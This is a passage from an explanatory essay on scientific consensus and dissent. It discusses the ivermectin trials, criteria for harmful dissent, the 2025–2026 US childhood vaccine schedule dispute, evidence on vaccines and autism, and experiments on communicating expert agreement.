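The economist Nicoli Nattrass instead compared the rest of the country with the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy. According to the campaign website AIDSTruth, she estimated that the rest of the country could have prevented about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 by following the province's example. The two estimates cover different periods, but both are in the hundreds of thousands.

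### Ivermectin for COVID-19

Ivermectin is a cheap and valuable drug against parasitic worms. In April 2020 Australian researchers reported that it stopped the COVID-19 virus from multiplying in laboratory cells, though at concentrations far higher than normal doses produce in patients. Small studies then reported large benefits. Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt reported about 90 per cent fewer deaths among treated patients. In Argentina, Hector Carvallo reported that none of 788 health workers who took the drug caught the virus, compared with 237 of 407 who did not. In December 2020 the intensive care doctor Pierre Kory told a US Senate committee, "If you take it, you will not get sick."

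In July 2021 Andrew Hill and colleagues pooled 11 trials and found 56 per cent fewer deaths with ivermectin. That month the website hosting the Egyptian study withdrew it. Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, had noticed plagiarised passages and opened the data file by guessing its password, 1234. He and several data analysts found what looked like dozens of duplicated patients, and some who had apparently died before the study began. A hospital that Carvallo had listed as a participating site told BuzzFeed News that it had no record of his research. Hill's team redid their analysis and concluded that the survival benefit depended on studies with a high risk of bias or possible fraud.

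Some of the positive results for ivermectin may have had an innocent explanation. Avi Bitterman and colleagues found that the trials that reported fewer deaths came mainly from regions where the intestinal worm *Strongyloides* is common. Doctors treat severe COVID-19 with steroids, which can turn a mild worm infection into a fatal one, so ivermectin may have saved some of these patients by killing their worms.

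Several large trials followed:

| Trial | Patients compared | Outcome | With ivermectin | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER, Brazil, 2022 | 1,358 | Hospital admission or a long emergency visit | 14.7% | 16.3% |
| ACTIV-6, United States, 2022 | 1,591 | Median time to recovery | 12 days | 13 days |
| ACTIV-6, higher dose, 2023 | 1,206 | Median time to recovery | 11 days | 11 days |
| PRINCIPLE, United Kingdom, 2024 | 5,413 | Self-reported recovery | About two days sooner | (comparison) |

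Chance could easily explain the differences between the treatment and placebo groups in the first three trials. The British trial had no placebo, so its patients knew what they were taking, and it found no reduction in hospital admissions or deaths. The Brazilian result on its own was compatible with anything from a 30 per cent reduction in risk to a 16 per cent increase. When supporters objected that the doses had been too low, the second American trial gave a 50 per cent higher daily dose for twice as long and still found no benefit. A small effect remains possible, but the trials rule out the huge effects reported in the early studies.

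### Conditions for harmful dissent

An obvious way to identify bad dissent is to look at the dissenters' motives. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, reject this test because outsiders can rarely establish what motivates a scientist. Sincere people can also do harm, and scientists who want fame or money often do good research. They propose instead that dissent from a hypothesis impedes the growth of knowledge if it meets four conditions:

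1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
3. The research protects producers from the risk of a false alarm by exposing the public to more risk.
4. These two risks fall largely on different people.

About 90 per cent of government-funded studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, linked it to harmful effects, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry's researchers had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles. This broke a basic rule of toxicology, that test animals must be able to respond to the kind of substance being tested. Using these rats made a false alarm less likely, which suited the manufacturers, but it also increased the chance of missing a real danger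 to the public.

Such dissent can slow science down as well as mislead the public. In 2005, after two critics attacked a well-known graph of past temperatures, the congressman Joe Barton demanded that the climate scientist Michael Mann hand over details of his funding, computer code and research history. Mann had to get legal advice, and replying took time away from his research. Biddle and Leuschner contrast this with bad research disputing Einstein's account of simultaneity, which physicists could ignore because no powerful group stands to gain from it.

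The four conditions describe tobacco research well, but they fit the other two disputes poorly. Mbeki believed he was protecting patients from the makers of AZT. Patients would be harmed by going without the drug if he was wrong, and by taking it if it was as toxic as he believed. Patients also faced both risks with ivermectin, since they could take a useless drug or miss a good one. Biddle and Leuschner say only that dissent which meets all four conditions is harmful, not that all harmful dissent meets them. These cases therefore do not refute their claim, but they show that dissent can fail to meet the conditions and still lead to many deaths.

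*On epistemically detrimental dissent* argues that the damage requires skewed science and an effective way of spreading it, while severe consequences and outside agendas only make it more likely. This account fits South Africa better, where a president spread the skewed science. But an outsider would still have to recognise skewed science. The second condition, a break with established standards, can mislead here, because the aerosol scientists also broke with one when they asked infection specialists to accept evidence other than trials.

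Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, also suggests asking what best explains the dissent. If a financial interest explains it better than the evidence does, outsiders can set the dissent aside and still treat the remaining agreement as a sign of knowledge. This works for tobacco, where internal documents later revealed the plan to manufacture doubt. It is less useful during a dispute, when such documents are still secret.

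### When critics become suspects

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any set of conditions can reliably separate harmful dissent from legitimate dissent. They object to hiding dissent, silencing it or discrediting the people who express it, because each can also remove criticism that science needs. As Miller summarises their argument, the demand for a united front gives the public a false picture of science and sets a standard that science can't meet. People who expect scientists to be unanimous before a government acts will treat any dissent as a reason to wait.

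The public health researcher Michael Siegel had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects of secondhand smoke exposure?*, he criticised anti-smoking groups for exaggerating what a brief exposure to other people's smoke does to a healthy heart. By his own account, fellow campaigners accused him of taking tobacco money, which his record makes implausible, and expelled him from an email discussion list.

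The legal scholars Jacob Hale Russell and Dennis Patterson argue that during the pandemic many people wrongly applied the label "merchants of doubt" to scientists who questioned lockdowns or school closures. The label comes from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which Oreskes and Conway described the tobacco strategy. The book had about 6,000 citations when Russell and Patterson looked, and almost 800 of the citing works discussed COVID-19. Russell and Patterson object that no single industry stood to gain from all these scientists' views, that several of the scientists had held their views before they met their alleged backers, and that there was not yet a settled consensus on the new disease to undermine.

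They are right that a donor's politics cannot refute a scientist's argument. Their case is weaker when they extend it to amateurs on social media. They cite a study that found that opponents of masks made polished graphs and discussed the limits of their data, and conclude that these opponents were practising a science of their own. But the early ivermectin papers also had tables and statistics, so the use of scientific methods is a reason to check someone's work but not to believe it.

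### Censorship of scientists, and by them

If 20 per cent of a field doubts a claim but half of the doubters are afraid to say so, dissenters will make up only 11 per cent of those who speak.

Shir-Raz, Elisha and colleagues (2022), in *Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy*, interviewed 13 accomplished doctors and scientists who said they had suffered for challenging official positions on COVID-19. They described losing jobs, facing official investigations and having papers retracted. The study cannot show how common such experiences were, because the researchers chose people who reported them. Nor did it establish whether each retraction was unjust, and an author may be unable to tell whether a journal retracted a paper because of bad data or to silence them.

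In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023), Cory Clark and colleagues argue that researchers who suppress findings often have good intentions, such as protecting vulnerable groups. They cite a survey of American academics in which 34 per cent said peers had pressed them to avoid controversial research. The survey covered all academic fields, so it is poor evidence about epidemiology in particular.

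During the pandemic, Facebook suppressed a claim too early. In February 2021 it began removing posts that said the virus was man-made, and it stopped in May, when the question of a laboratory origin had become respectable again. Scientists who defended official positions also came under pressure to keep quiet. In a 2021 survey by the journal *Nature*, 15 per cent of 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19 reported death threats. Scientists who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to reply, so the true proportion could be lower.

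Revealing who paid for a study gives readers information they need without silencing anybody. So do minority reports, which *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* also recommends. Removing an argument prevents outsiders from seeing whether anyone can answer it.

### Tests a layperson can apply

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman described five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when two experts disagree:

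1. The arguments each expert gives, including how well each one answers the other.
2. How many other experts agree with each side.
3. What independent assessors think of the experts, including their qualifications.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their past record of being right.

A layperson who can't follow a technical argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other changes the subject. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when the experts are not independent. Track records are the most direct evidence of reliability, provided the earlier questions have since been settled in a way laypeople can check, as happens with a predicted eclipse.

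Elizabeth Anderson, who defends relying on experts, uses similar criteria but pays more attention to conduct. She ranks people by how close their training and research are to the question, so an active specialist counts for more than a distinguished scientist from another field. Her signs of dishonesty include hidden conflicts of interest, quotations taken out of context and misrepresentation of opponents. She also asks whether experts submit their work to peer review, and whether they keep repeating refuted claims without answering the refutation. After these checks, she asks whether the trustworthy experts agree.

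Duesberg's case shows why no single criterion is enough. He was a leading expert on retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs, and nobody has shown that an industry paid him to dissent. But almost all the specialists disagreed with him, and he kept blaming AZT although the deaths began before doctors used it, as any reader could check.

### The case against doing your own research

Neil Levy argues in *Do your own research!* (2022) that laypeople who investigate technical questions for themselves are likely to end up knowing less. They can't tell which studies matter, they miss what specialists know from experience, and they may see a misleading selection of the evidence. Suppose experts agree on 100 claims and are right about 95 of them. A layperson who spots half of the experts' mistakes but wrongly rejects a tenth of the true claims will be right about only 88.

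Some evidence supports him. In five experiments that Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in *Nature*, people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them. Christine Maggiore is a sadder example. According to *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, she tested positive for HIV in 1992 and volunteered as an HIV educator until she met Duesberg. She later wrote a popular book questioning the science of AIDS. She refused HIV drugs and died of pneumonia in 2008.

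Levy's critics can point out that deferring to experts also takes research, because somebody has to find out which experts are relevant, whether they agree and on exactly what. Early in an epidemic there may be no consensus to defer to. Outsiders also sometimes improve the science. American AIDS activists in the late 1980s taught themselves enough about clinical trials to persuade researchers to change how they ran them, and a student exposed the Egyptian ivermectin study.

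These examples weaken Levy's argument less than they seem to. The activists worked with researchers, and Lawrence passed his suspicions to people who could check the data, so neither relied on private judgement alone. Levy recommends that laypeople read to understand the experts' view, without expecting to overturn it. That is sensible advice on a settled question such as the cause of AIDS, but on a new drug, a layperson does better to investigate the dispute than to try to work out the pharmacology.

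### Judging the ivermectin dispute

By August 2021 a careful layperson could have found the following, mostly from news reports and official websites:

| Goldman's evidence | What a layperson could find | Which way it pointed |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Supporters cited dozens of studies. Critics named specific faults in them, including the duplicated patients | Against |
| Agreement | The WHO and the European Medicines Agency advised against using it outside trials. A US treatment panel saw too little evidence either way | Mostly against |
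| Independent assessment | Reviewers for Cochrane found the evidence too weak to say whether it worked | Undecided |
| Interests | Merck, which sells ivermectin, said there was no meaningful evidence for it, but was developing a rival pill. Some telemedicine companies sold prescriptions for it | Neither way |
| Track record | Kory had recommended steroids for severe COVID-19 before a large trial showed that they saved lives | For |

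At that point it was reasonable to conclude that ivermectin was unproven and almost certainly far less effective than its supporters claimed, but it was too early to say that it did not work. That month the US Food and Drug Administration warned people against taking the drug with the message "You are not a horse. You are not a cow." Some Americans had poisoned themselves with the veterinary version, so a warning was justified, but the joke left out that doctors have prescribed ivermectin to people for decades. In 2024 the agency agreed to remove the message to settle a lawsuit.

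Anderson's questions about conduct became easier to answer as the evidence came in. Hill had published one of the most favourable analyses of ivermectin and corrected it when he learned of the apparent fraud. The doctors' group that Kory co-founded kept recommending the drug after the large trials had failed to find a worthwhile benefit. A layperson could see which of them had responded to the new evidence without understanding confidence intervals.

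## Who speaks for the consensus when official bodies contradict each other?

A layperson unsure about ivermectin in 2021 could look up what official bodies advised. Doing so helps less in the American vaccine dispute of 2025 and 2026, because the official bodies contradict one another. The Trump administration favours a shorter list of childhood vaccines than many states and the leading medical societies recommend. Each side says that scientific agreement supports it and dismisses the agreement that the other cites.

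For decades, expert opinion on vaccines usually came from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a group of outside specialists who advise the CDC. According to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), its working groups review the evidence, the committee votes in public, and the CDC's director decides whether to accept the result. The votes also affect what insurers cover and which vaccines the government buys for poorer children.

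In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. He accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest. Researchers later reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. The dispute then moved quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
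| 19 November 2025 | The CDC withdraws its assurance that vaccines do not cause autism |
| 5 December 2025 | Kennedy's ACIP votes to stop recommending hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. President Trump orders a comparison with "peer, developed countries" |
| 5 January 2026 | The CDC's acting director cuts the diseases covered for all children from 18 to 11, without consulting ACIP |
| 16 March 2026 | A federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocks the new schedule, 13 of Kennedy's appointees and the votes ACIP had taken under him |
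| 29 April 2026 | The government appeals |
| 29 May 2026 | An executive order makes the study behind the new schedule a "guiding resource" for the government |
| 10 August 2026 | A second order declares the 11-disease list the "Gold Standard" |
| 6 October 2026 | Appeal judges hear the case |

The figure of 18 includes an antibody injection that protects babies against RSV, a respiratory virus. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) notes that the January schedule moved this injection to another category but still recommended it for the same babies. The schedule did change its advice on six vaccines, against rotavirus, influenza, COVID-19, meningococcal disease, hepatitis A and hepatitis B. For most children, it left these to "shared clinical decision-making" between parents and doctors. Insurers would still pay for them.

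Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory committees and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* that the government contested only the block on the appointees. At the hearing, the chief appeal judge complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed that block. In September a judge in California let a group of states pursue a separate challenge, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

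The year is therefore ending with two federal lists. Murphy's order restored the CDC schedule of May 2025, and the government has not appealed the restoration. But the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) tells federal agencies to promote the shorter list as far as the law allows and advises states to reconsider which vaccines their schools require. Raymond reported in October that ACIP had not met since the ruling, and in November the IDSA Reporter still described the committee's work as disrupted. The health department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December.

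### Testing the "international consensus"

Kennedy said in 2025 that "trusting the experts is not a feature of science". In January 2026 he said he was "aligning the U.S. childhood vaccine schedule with international consensus", according to *CDC Acts on Presidential Memorandum to Update Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026), a press release from his department, HHS.

Kennedy's first remark is half right. Scientists should check one another's results, but nobody can check everything. His second remark is an appeal to experts, because other countries' vaccine schedules depend on the advice of expert committees. It is inconsistent to reject agreement among American experts as a reason to vaccinate a baby but accept agreement among Danish and German experts as a reason to stop. Kennedy could consistently answer that he distrusts only experts with ties to drug companies, but his claim would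 still depend on what the foreign experts agree on.

The evidence for the claim is a comparison with 20 countries by two federal officials, Høeg and Kulldorff (2026), in *Assessment of the U.S. Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule*. Martin Kulldorff was one of the three authors of the Great Barrington Declaration, and another, Jay Bhattacharya, helped present the resulting recommendations to the CDC. They call a vaccine a "consensus vaccine" if all the peer countries recommend it for every child. Their own figures show how much depends on that definition:

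| Vaccine | Peer countries recommending it for all children | January 2026 US schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Measles | 20 of 20 | All children |
| Mumps | 19 (not Japan) | All children |
| Hepatitis B | 18, of which 2 give it to every newborn | High-risk children, otherwise parents and doctors decide |
| Rotavirus | 17 | Parents and doctors decide |
| Meningococcal disease | 15 | High-risk children, otherwise parents and doctors decide |
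| Hepatitis A | 1 (Greece) | High-risk children, otherwise parents and doctors decide |

A rule that requires near-unanimity lets two or three countries remove a vaccine from the list. On rotavirus, the new schedule matches those of Belgium, Denmark and Portugal rather than those of the other 17 countries. If countries don't all agree that every child should have a vaccine, it doesn't follow that they agree most children can do without it. On hepatitis A, though, the administration's position does match that of the other countries.

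Hepatitis B shows how the wording can mislead. Høeg and Kulldorff are right that most of the 20 peer countries do not vaccinate all newborns whose mothers test negative. But 18 of them recommend the vaccine for all children at some age, and the new American schedule does not.

KFF's *The New Federal Vaccine Schedule for Children* (2026), from an American health policy organisation, finds that the new schedule makes the United States an outlier. It is the same as Denmark's with chickenpox added, and Denmark covers fewer diseases than any other country in the 20-country comparison. At least ten of the 20 cover 14 or more. The old schedule was also an outlier, because it covered more diseases than any of them. The administration moved the United States from the top of the range almost to the bottom, below most of the countries it was supposed to be joining.

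Some critics overstated their case as well. *The myth of an over-vaccinated America*, a commentary from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, argued that the United States was already in line with its peers, most of which vaccinate young children against 12 to 15 diseases. The 2024 US schedule, which ran to age 18, covered 17 diseases.

Counting injections adds to the confusion. Trump spoke of "requiring 72 jabs" when he signed the August order, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Signs an Executive Order on Vaccination Schedules* (2026). Høeg and Kulldorff count between 57 and 71 vaccinations up to age 18, or as many as 72 with the RSV antibody. Yearly shots against influenza and COVID-19 account for at least 34 of them. The federal schedule does not require any vaccines, because the states decide which ones children need for school.

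### Why agreement between schedules is not agreement between experts

A national vaccine schedule is an interface consensus, which depends on values, costs and the health system as well as on the science. For example, the Congressional Research Service reports that rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children, was about equally common in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden before vaccination. Danish officials found that it put more than a thousand people in hospital each year but killed only about one child every five years. Their programme aims to prevent death and lasting harm, so they left the vaccine out. The other three countries gave more weight to avoiding hospital stays and recommended it, so the schedules could differ even if experts in all four countries agreed on every fact about the virus.

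The United States has more reason than Denmark to prevent hospital admissions for rotavirus, because some American families live far from a hospital or cannot easily afford one. Before the vaccine arrived in 2006, the virus caused 55,000 to 70,000 admissions and 20 to 60 deaths a year among American children under five. Høeg and Kulldorff give a much lower figure of 3.3 deaths a year, because they count only death certificates that list the virus. The Congressional Research Service finds that the assessment contains almost nothing about the American health system and does not explain how the officials chose the "peer" countries.

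The committees behind 20 vaccine schedules have read many of the same trials, so the schedules are not 20 independent judgements. A country that adopts another's schedule adds no evidence, though KFF knows of no rich country that has based its vaccine decisions only on what a peer does.

### The administration's best case

The best argument for a shorter schedule, which does not depend on an international consensus, is that vaccines differ greatly in how much they benefit a healthy child, and parents who doubt the less important ones may come to doubt them all. Danish officials gave this reason for not recommending hepatitis B vaccine to everyone. In the United States, the share of schoolchildren vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella fell from 95.2 to 92.7 per cent in the four years after the pandemic began, as trust in health care declined. Fewer than one child in ten had the COVID-19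 booster that the CDC was recommending for all children in 2023.

Høeg and Kulldorff add that some of the vaccines prevent very little illness. Hepatitis A kills about one American in ten million each year. Meningococcal disease affects about one in a million, and the WHO advised in 2011 that countries with fewer than 20 cases per million should vaccinate only people at high risk. Most peer countries also achieve high vaccination rates without mandates.

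This is a reasonable case for reconsidering hepatitis A and meningococcal vaccines, though low rates of a disease can be partly due to vaccination. The case is much weaker for rotavirus, since vaccination had cut American hospital admissions for it by about 80 per cent by 2017. The assessment also cites no evidence that a shorter schedule would persuade more parents to accept the remaining vaccines. KFF warns that it could reduce uptake instead, because a vaccine that requires a discussion is easier to miss than one that every child gets.

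The administration also wants better evidence on safety, which it calls "gold standard science". A presidential order of May 2025 defines the term as research that is reproducible, transparent, open about uncertainty and subject to unbiased peer review, standards to which few scientists would object. In the vaccine dispute, officials often use the term to mean randomised trials against a placebo, and they cite the lack of such trials as a reason to stop recommending a vaccine for all children.

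Every vaccine on the schedule has been tested in clinical trials, but many of these trials compared a new vaccine with an older one, because giving children only a placebo can be unethical when an effective vaccine exists. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, called for more research on the schedule as a whole but warned that a trial that left some children unvaccinated would "needlessly endanger" them. Høeg and Kulldorff suggest randomly varying the age of vaccination instead, which is less objectionable but still leaves some children unprotected for longer.

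The August order falls short of the administration's own standard. It recommends replacing the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) with three separate shots, once manufacturers supply them, and giving all childhood vaccines at separate visits where possible. The assessment it cites did not examine the timing of vaccines, and the order recommends separate visits while still asking a task force to study timing. Denmark, the administration's model, uses the combined vaccine and needs only 11 injections to cover ten diseases because it combines so many vaccines.

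### Vaccines and autism

CBS News' *Trump signs order on childhood vaccination recommendations, citing autism* (2026) reports that the president cited autism as his reason for the August order, though the order's text never mentions it. The CDC had already changed its position in November 2025, when it wrote on its website that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim because studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk, and a footnote explained that it remained because of an agreement with the chairman of the Senate health committee.

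The largest studies are cohort studies, which follow vaccinated and unvaccinated children and compare how many develop the condition. Kreesten Madsen, Anders Hviid and Niklas Andersson led the main Danish ones, and Anjali Jain led an American one that included younger siblings of autistic children:

| Study | Children | Comparison | Relative risk of autism (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen, 2002 | 537,303 | MMR or no MMR | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |
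| Hviid, 2003 | 467,450 | Vaccine with or without a mercury preservative | 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) |
| Jain, 2015 | 95,727, of whom 1,929 had an autistic older sibling | Two doses of MMR or none, among those 1,929 | 0.56 (0.31 to 1.01) |
| Hviid, 2019 | 657,461 | MMR or no MMR | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02) |
| Andersson, 2025 | About 1.2 million | Each extra milligram of aluminium from vaccines | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.97), for all developmental disorders |

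A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference. Hviid's 2019 interval for MMR and autism is narrow, unlike the Cochrane review's interval for masks and laboratory-confirmed infections, so it is good evidence that the vaccine has no substantial effect on autism risk. The top of the interval is a 2 per cent increase in risk. Because about 1 per cent of the children in the study had a diagnosis of autism, that increase would mean about one extra case for every 5,000 children vaccinated.

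No study can rule out every possible effect, however small. If MMR caused autism in one child in a million, even a study of every child in Denmark would miss it. So when large studies find no link, any effect must be too small for them to detect. The CDC's new wording treats the question as open because a link has not been proved impossible, but no medicine or food could meet that standard.

The CDC had a better point when it said the old claim was too broad. Most of the research concerns MMR and two ingredients, and independent reviewers have found too few good studies of some infant vaccines to draw a conclusion about autism. A more exact statement would be that large studies have found no increase in autism from MMR, the mercury preservative or aluminium, and that nobody has produced good evidence that any other vaccine causes it.

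Cohort studies can also mislead, as the studies of hormone therapy did. Parents who notice early signs of autism may delay vaccination, which would make the vaccine look safer than it is. But evidence with different weaknesses supports the same conclusion. The Japanese city of Yokohama stopped using MMR in 1993, and Hideo Honda and colleagues found that autism diagnoses continued to rise among children born afterwards. If MMR had been a major cause, diagnoses should have fallen.

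### Rival guidance

The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, published its own immunization schedule in January 2026, with routine protection against 18 diseases. In 2025 it had departed from the CDC's old advice by limiting its general recommendation of COVID-19 vaccine to children under two. Several other medical societies supported the academy's schedule.

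States also disagree about whose vaccine advice to follow. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in September 2025 to issue joint recommendations. KFF found that by January 2026, 24 states no longer relied on federal vaccine recommendations, up from 13 in September. Most of this change was in states led by Democrats, so the official advice a family gets may now depend on who its governor is.

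The societies can't fully replace ACIP. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called their guidance "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one". The societies' recommendations don't determine what the federal programme for poorer children pays for. Rochelle Walensky, a former director of the CDC, told a conference that nobody was dealing with questions such as whether babies need an extra early dose during a measles outbreak.

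The societies are also parties to the dispute. The Academy of Pediatrics and the Infectious Diseases Society of America are among the organisations suing the government, and the Academy has accepted donations from vaccine makers. Kennedy has received referral fees from a law firm that sues a vaccine maker. These interests do not show that either side is wrong.

### What a citizen can infer

The old ACIP's advice was evidence about a vaccine because the committee would probably have objected to a bad one. In 1999, for example, it withdrew its recommendation of an early rotavirus vaccine that had caused bowel obstructions in some babies.

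The CDC changed its position on vaccines and autism in November 2025, a few months after its leadership changed. No major new study had found a link. The new leadership explains the revised position much better than new evidence does, so the revision gives people little reason to change their view of vaccines. It is also not a reason to distrust everything the CDC publishes, such as its counts of measles cases. Demetre Daskalakis, who resigned from a senior post at the CDC in protest in 2025, advises doctors to check the agency's pages against other sources.

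Foreign health authorities are a better guide to whether specialists agree than American medical societies, whose members have similar training and many of whom oppose Kennedy. The foreign authorities answer to different governments, and many would save public money by dropping a vaccine. All 20 countries in the administration's comparison recommend measles vaccine for every child, including Denmark, whose officials leave out vaccines they consider less important. In December 2025 the WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 recent studies and again found no causal link between vaccines and autism. A citizen can reasonably conclude that specialists still agree on this, even though the CDC no longer reports it.

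There is no similar consensus on how long the vaccine schedule should be, because specialists who accept the same facts can want different things from it. A parent can still ask a doctor for the figures on each vaccine. For the rotavirus vaccine, these are about 80 per cent fewer hospital admissions nationally, and a bowel obstruction in between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000 vaccinated babies.

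## Does telling people about a consensus change what they believe?

Agreement among specialists can only guide people who know about it, and many don't. *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports that 89 per cent of Czech doctors surveyed in February 2021 trusted the approved vaccines. When the researchers asked Czech adults the next month to guess the figure, the most common answer was 50 per cent.

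The gateway belief model is a theory about what happens when somebody corrects such a mistake. van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, first tested it in an experiment. It has three steps:

1. A message such as "97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate" raises a person's estimate of how many experts agree.
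2. The higher estimate makes the person more inclined to believe the claim and to worry about it. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025) attributes this mainly to a mental shortcut, that whatever experts agree on is probably correct.
3. The stronger belief and worry increase support for action, such as a climate policy or a vaccination programme.

The first step is easy, since a person can accept that most doctors trust a vaccine and still refuse it. The later steps are harder, so a message should have less effect on them.

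### The size of the effect

van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, pooled 43 randomised experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Reading one message raised people's estimates of expert agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and their belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. The average person who saw a message would therefore rank above about 71 per cent of the people who had not seen it on the first measure, but above only 55 per cent on the second.

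Even these figures may be a little high. Some teams registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. Their experiments gave averages of 0.36 and 0.08, and the 0.08 could be due to chance. Only two of the 43 experiments concerned vaccines, too few to support a conclusion about them.

Most of this research came from the United States. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people online, about two-thirds of them graduates. Before seeing any message, they underestimated the 97 per cent agreement by 12 points on average. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a control message, the usual 97 per cent message, or a longer one adding that 88 per cent of climate experts call climate change a crisis. The usual message had these effects,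 in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect of the 97 per cent message |
|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The longer message did no better. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that people already knew roughly how many experts see a crisis, and that 88 per cent agreement may be too low to persuade them.

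If about a fifth of each change carried over to the next step, the model would predict the figure for public action, since 0.5 would shrink to 0.1 and then to 0.02. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.02 would take nearly 80,000 people, and this comparison had 7,000. The study therefore rules out a substantial immediate effect on support for policy, but not a very small one.

### Kahan's objections

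In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), the Yale legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalysed the data from the original experiment. People who read the message ended up with higher estimates of agreement, but their beliefs about climate change and their support for action did not differ significantly from those of a control group that had not read it. The 2015 article left out this comparison and relied instead on a statistical model of the whole chain.

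Such a model can indicate a causal chain that doesn't exist. The researchers randomly assign who sees the message, but not what each person then thinks about the experts. Someone who trusts scientists may both assume that they agree and believe what they say, so the two beliefs would be correlated even if neither caused the other. In a Polish survey reported in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (Czarnek and Kossowska, 2024), estimates of scientific agreement on COVID-19 vaccines had a correlation of 0.69 with belief that the vaccines work. Trust in scientists was closely related to both, and holding it constant reduces the correlation to about 0.38.

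The model's developers replied that it predicts an indirect effect, which can exist even when a simple comparison between groups shows no effect. They also ran a much larger experiment, with 6,301 Americans. *The Gateway Belief Model* (2019) reports that the results fitted the chain and that the message also directly increased support for action.

John Kerr and Marc Wilson tested whether people's estimates of scientific agreement predict their later beliefs about climate change. They followed 356 students and reported that the estimates did not. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach disputed this, citing their own analysis, in which earlier estimates did predict later beliefs. In an overview of the objections, Landrum and Slater add that some researchers who tried to extend the work failed to reproduce its findings.

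Kahan was right that the original data did not show a change in belief. Later experiments with proper control groups have shown a small one. The reason for it is less certain. People may be revising their estimates of how many scientists agree, but the message could also work by reminding them that the subject is serious.

Kahan's theory is that people accept or dismiss expertise according to whether it suits the values of their group. If so, consensus messages should irritate conservatives and could push them further from the scientists. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, tested this prediction with 20 experiments on 19,200 people. Conservatives may have felt more pressured by the messages, but there was no evidence that the messages backfired. In the 27-country study, people on the right and people with less trust in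 climate scientists revised their estimates of agreement slightly more than others did, probably because their estimates started lower.

People can accept the figure without accepting the claim. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, in *Learning from and about scientists*, found that consensus messages also affect what people think of the scientists. This makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. For someone who thinks climate scientists would blame humans whatever the evidence, the news that 97 per cent of them do so has a ratio close to 1, which makes it very weak evidence that humans are responsible. It may even confirm that person's suspicion that scientists follow one another.

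### Doctors and COVID-19 vaccines

Most of these experiments measured what people said minutes after reading one sentence on a screen. In *Reply to ‘Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma’*, Kahan and Carpenter called for more studies in real conditions, and their opponents agreed. The Czech experiment comes closest to this, because it followed what people did for nine months.

Bartoš and colleagues showed three charts from the survey of doctors to about half of a sample of 2,101 Czech adults on 15 March 2021, when few Czechs could yet get a vaccine. The charts gave the proportions of doctors who trusted the vaccines, wanted one themselves and would recommend them to patients. The other half, the control group, saw nothing about the survey. Two weeks later, those who had seen the charts estimated doctors' trust in the vaccines 5 points higher than the control group did. From July, when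 every adult could get a vaccine, they were about 4 points more likely to have had one, and the gap lasted until the study ended in November.

The researchers checked whether people were just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. They had a second polling company ask the same people about their vaccination, and only two contradicted their earlier claim to have had a vaccine. The researchers also asked participants for details from their official vaccination certificates.

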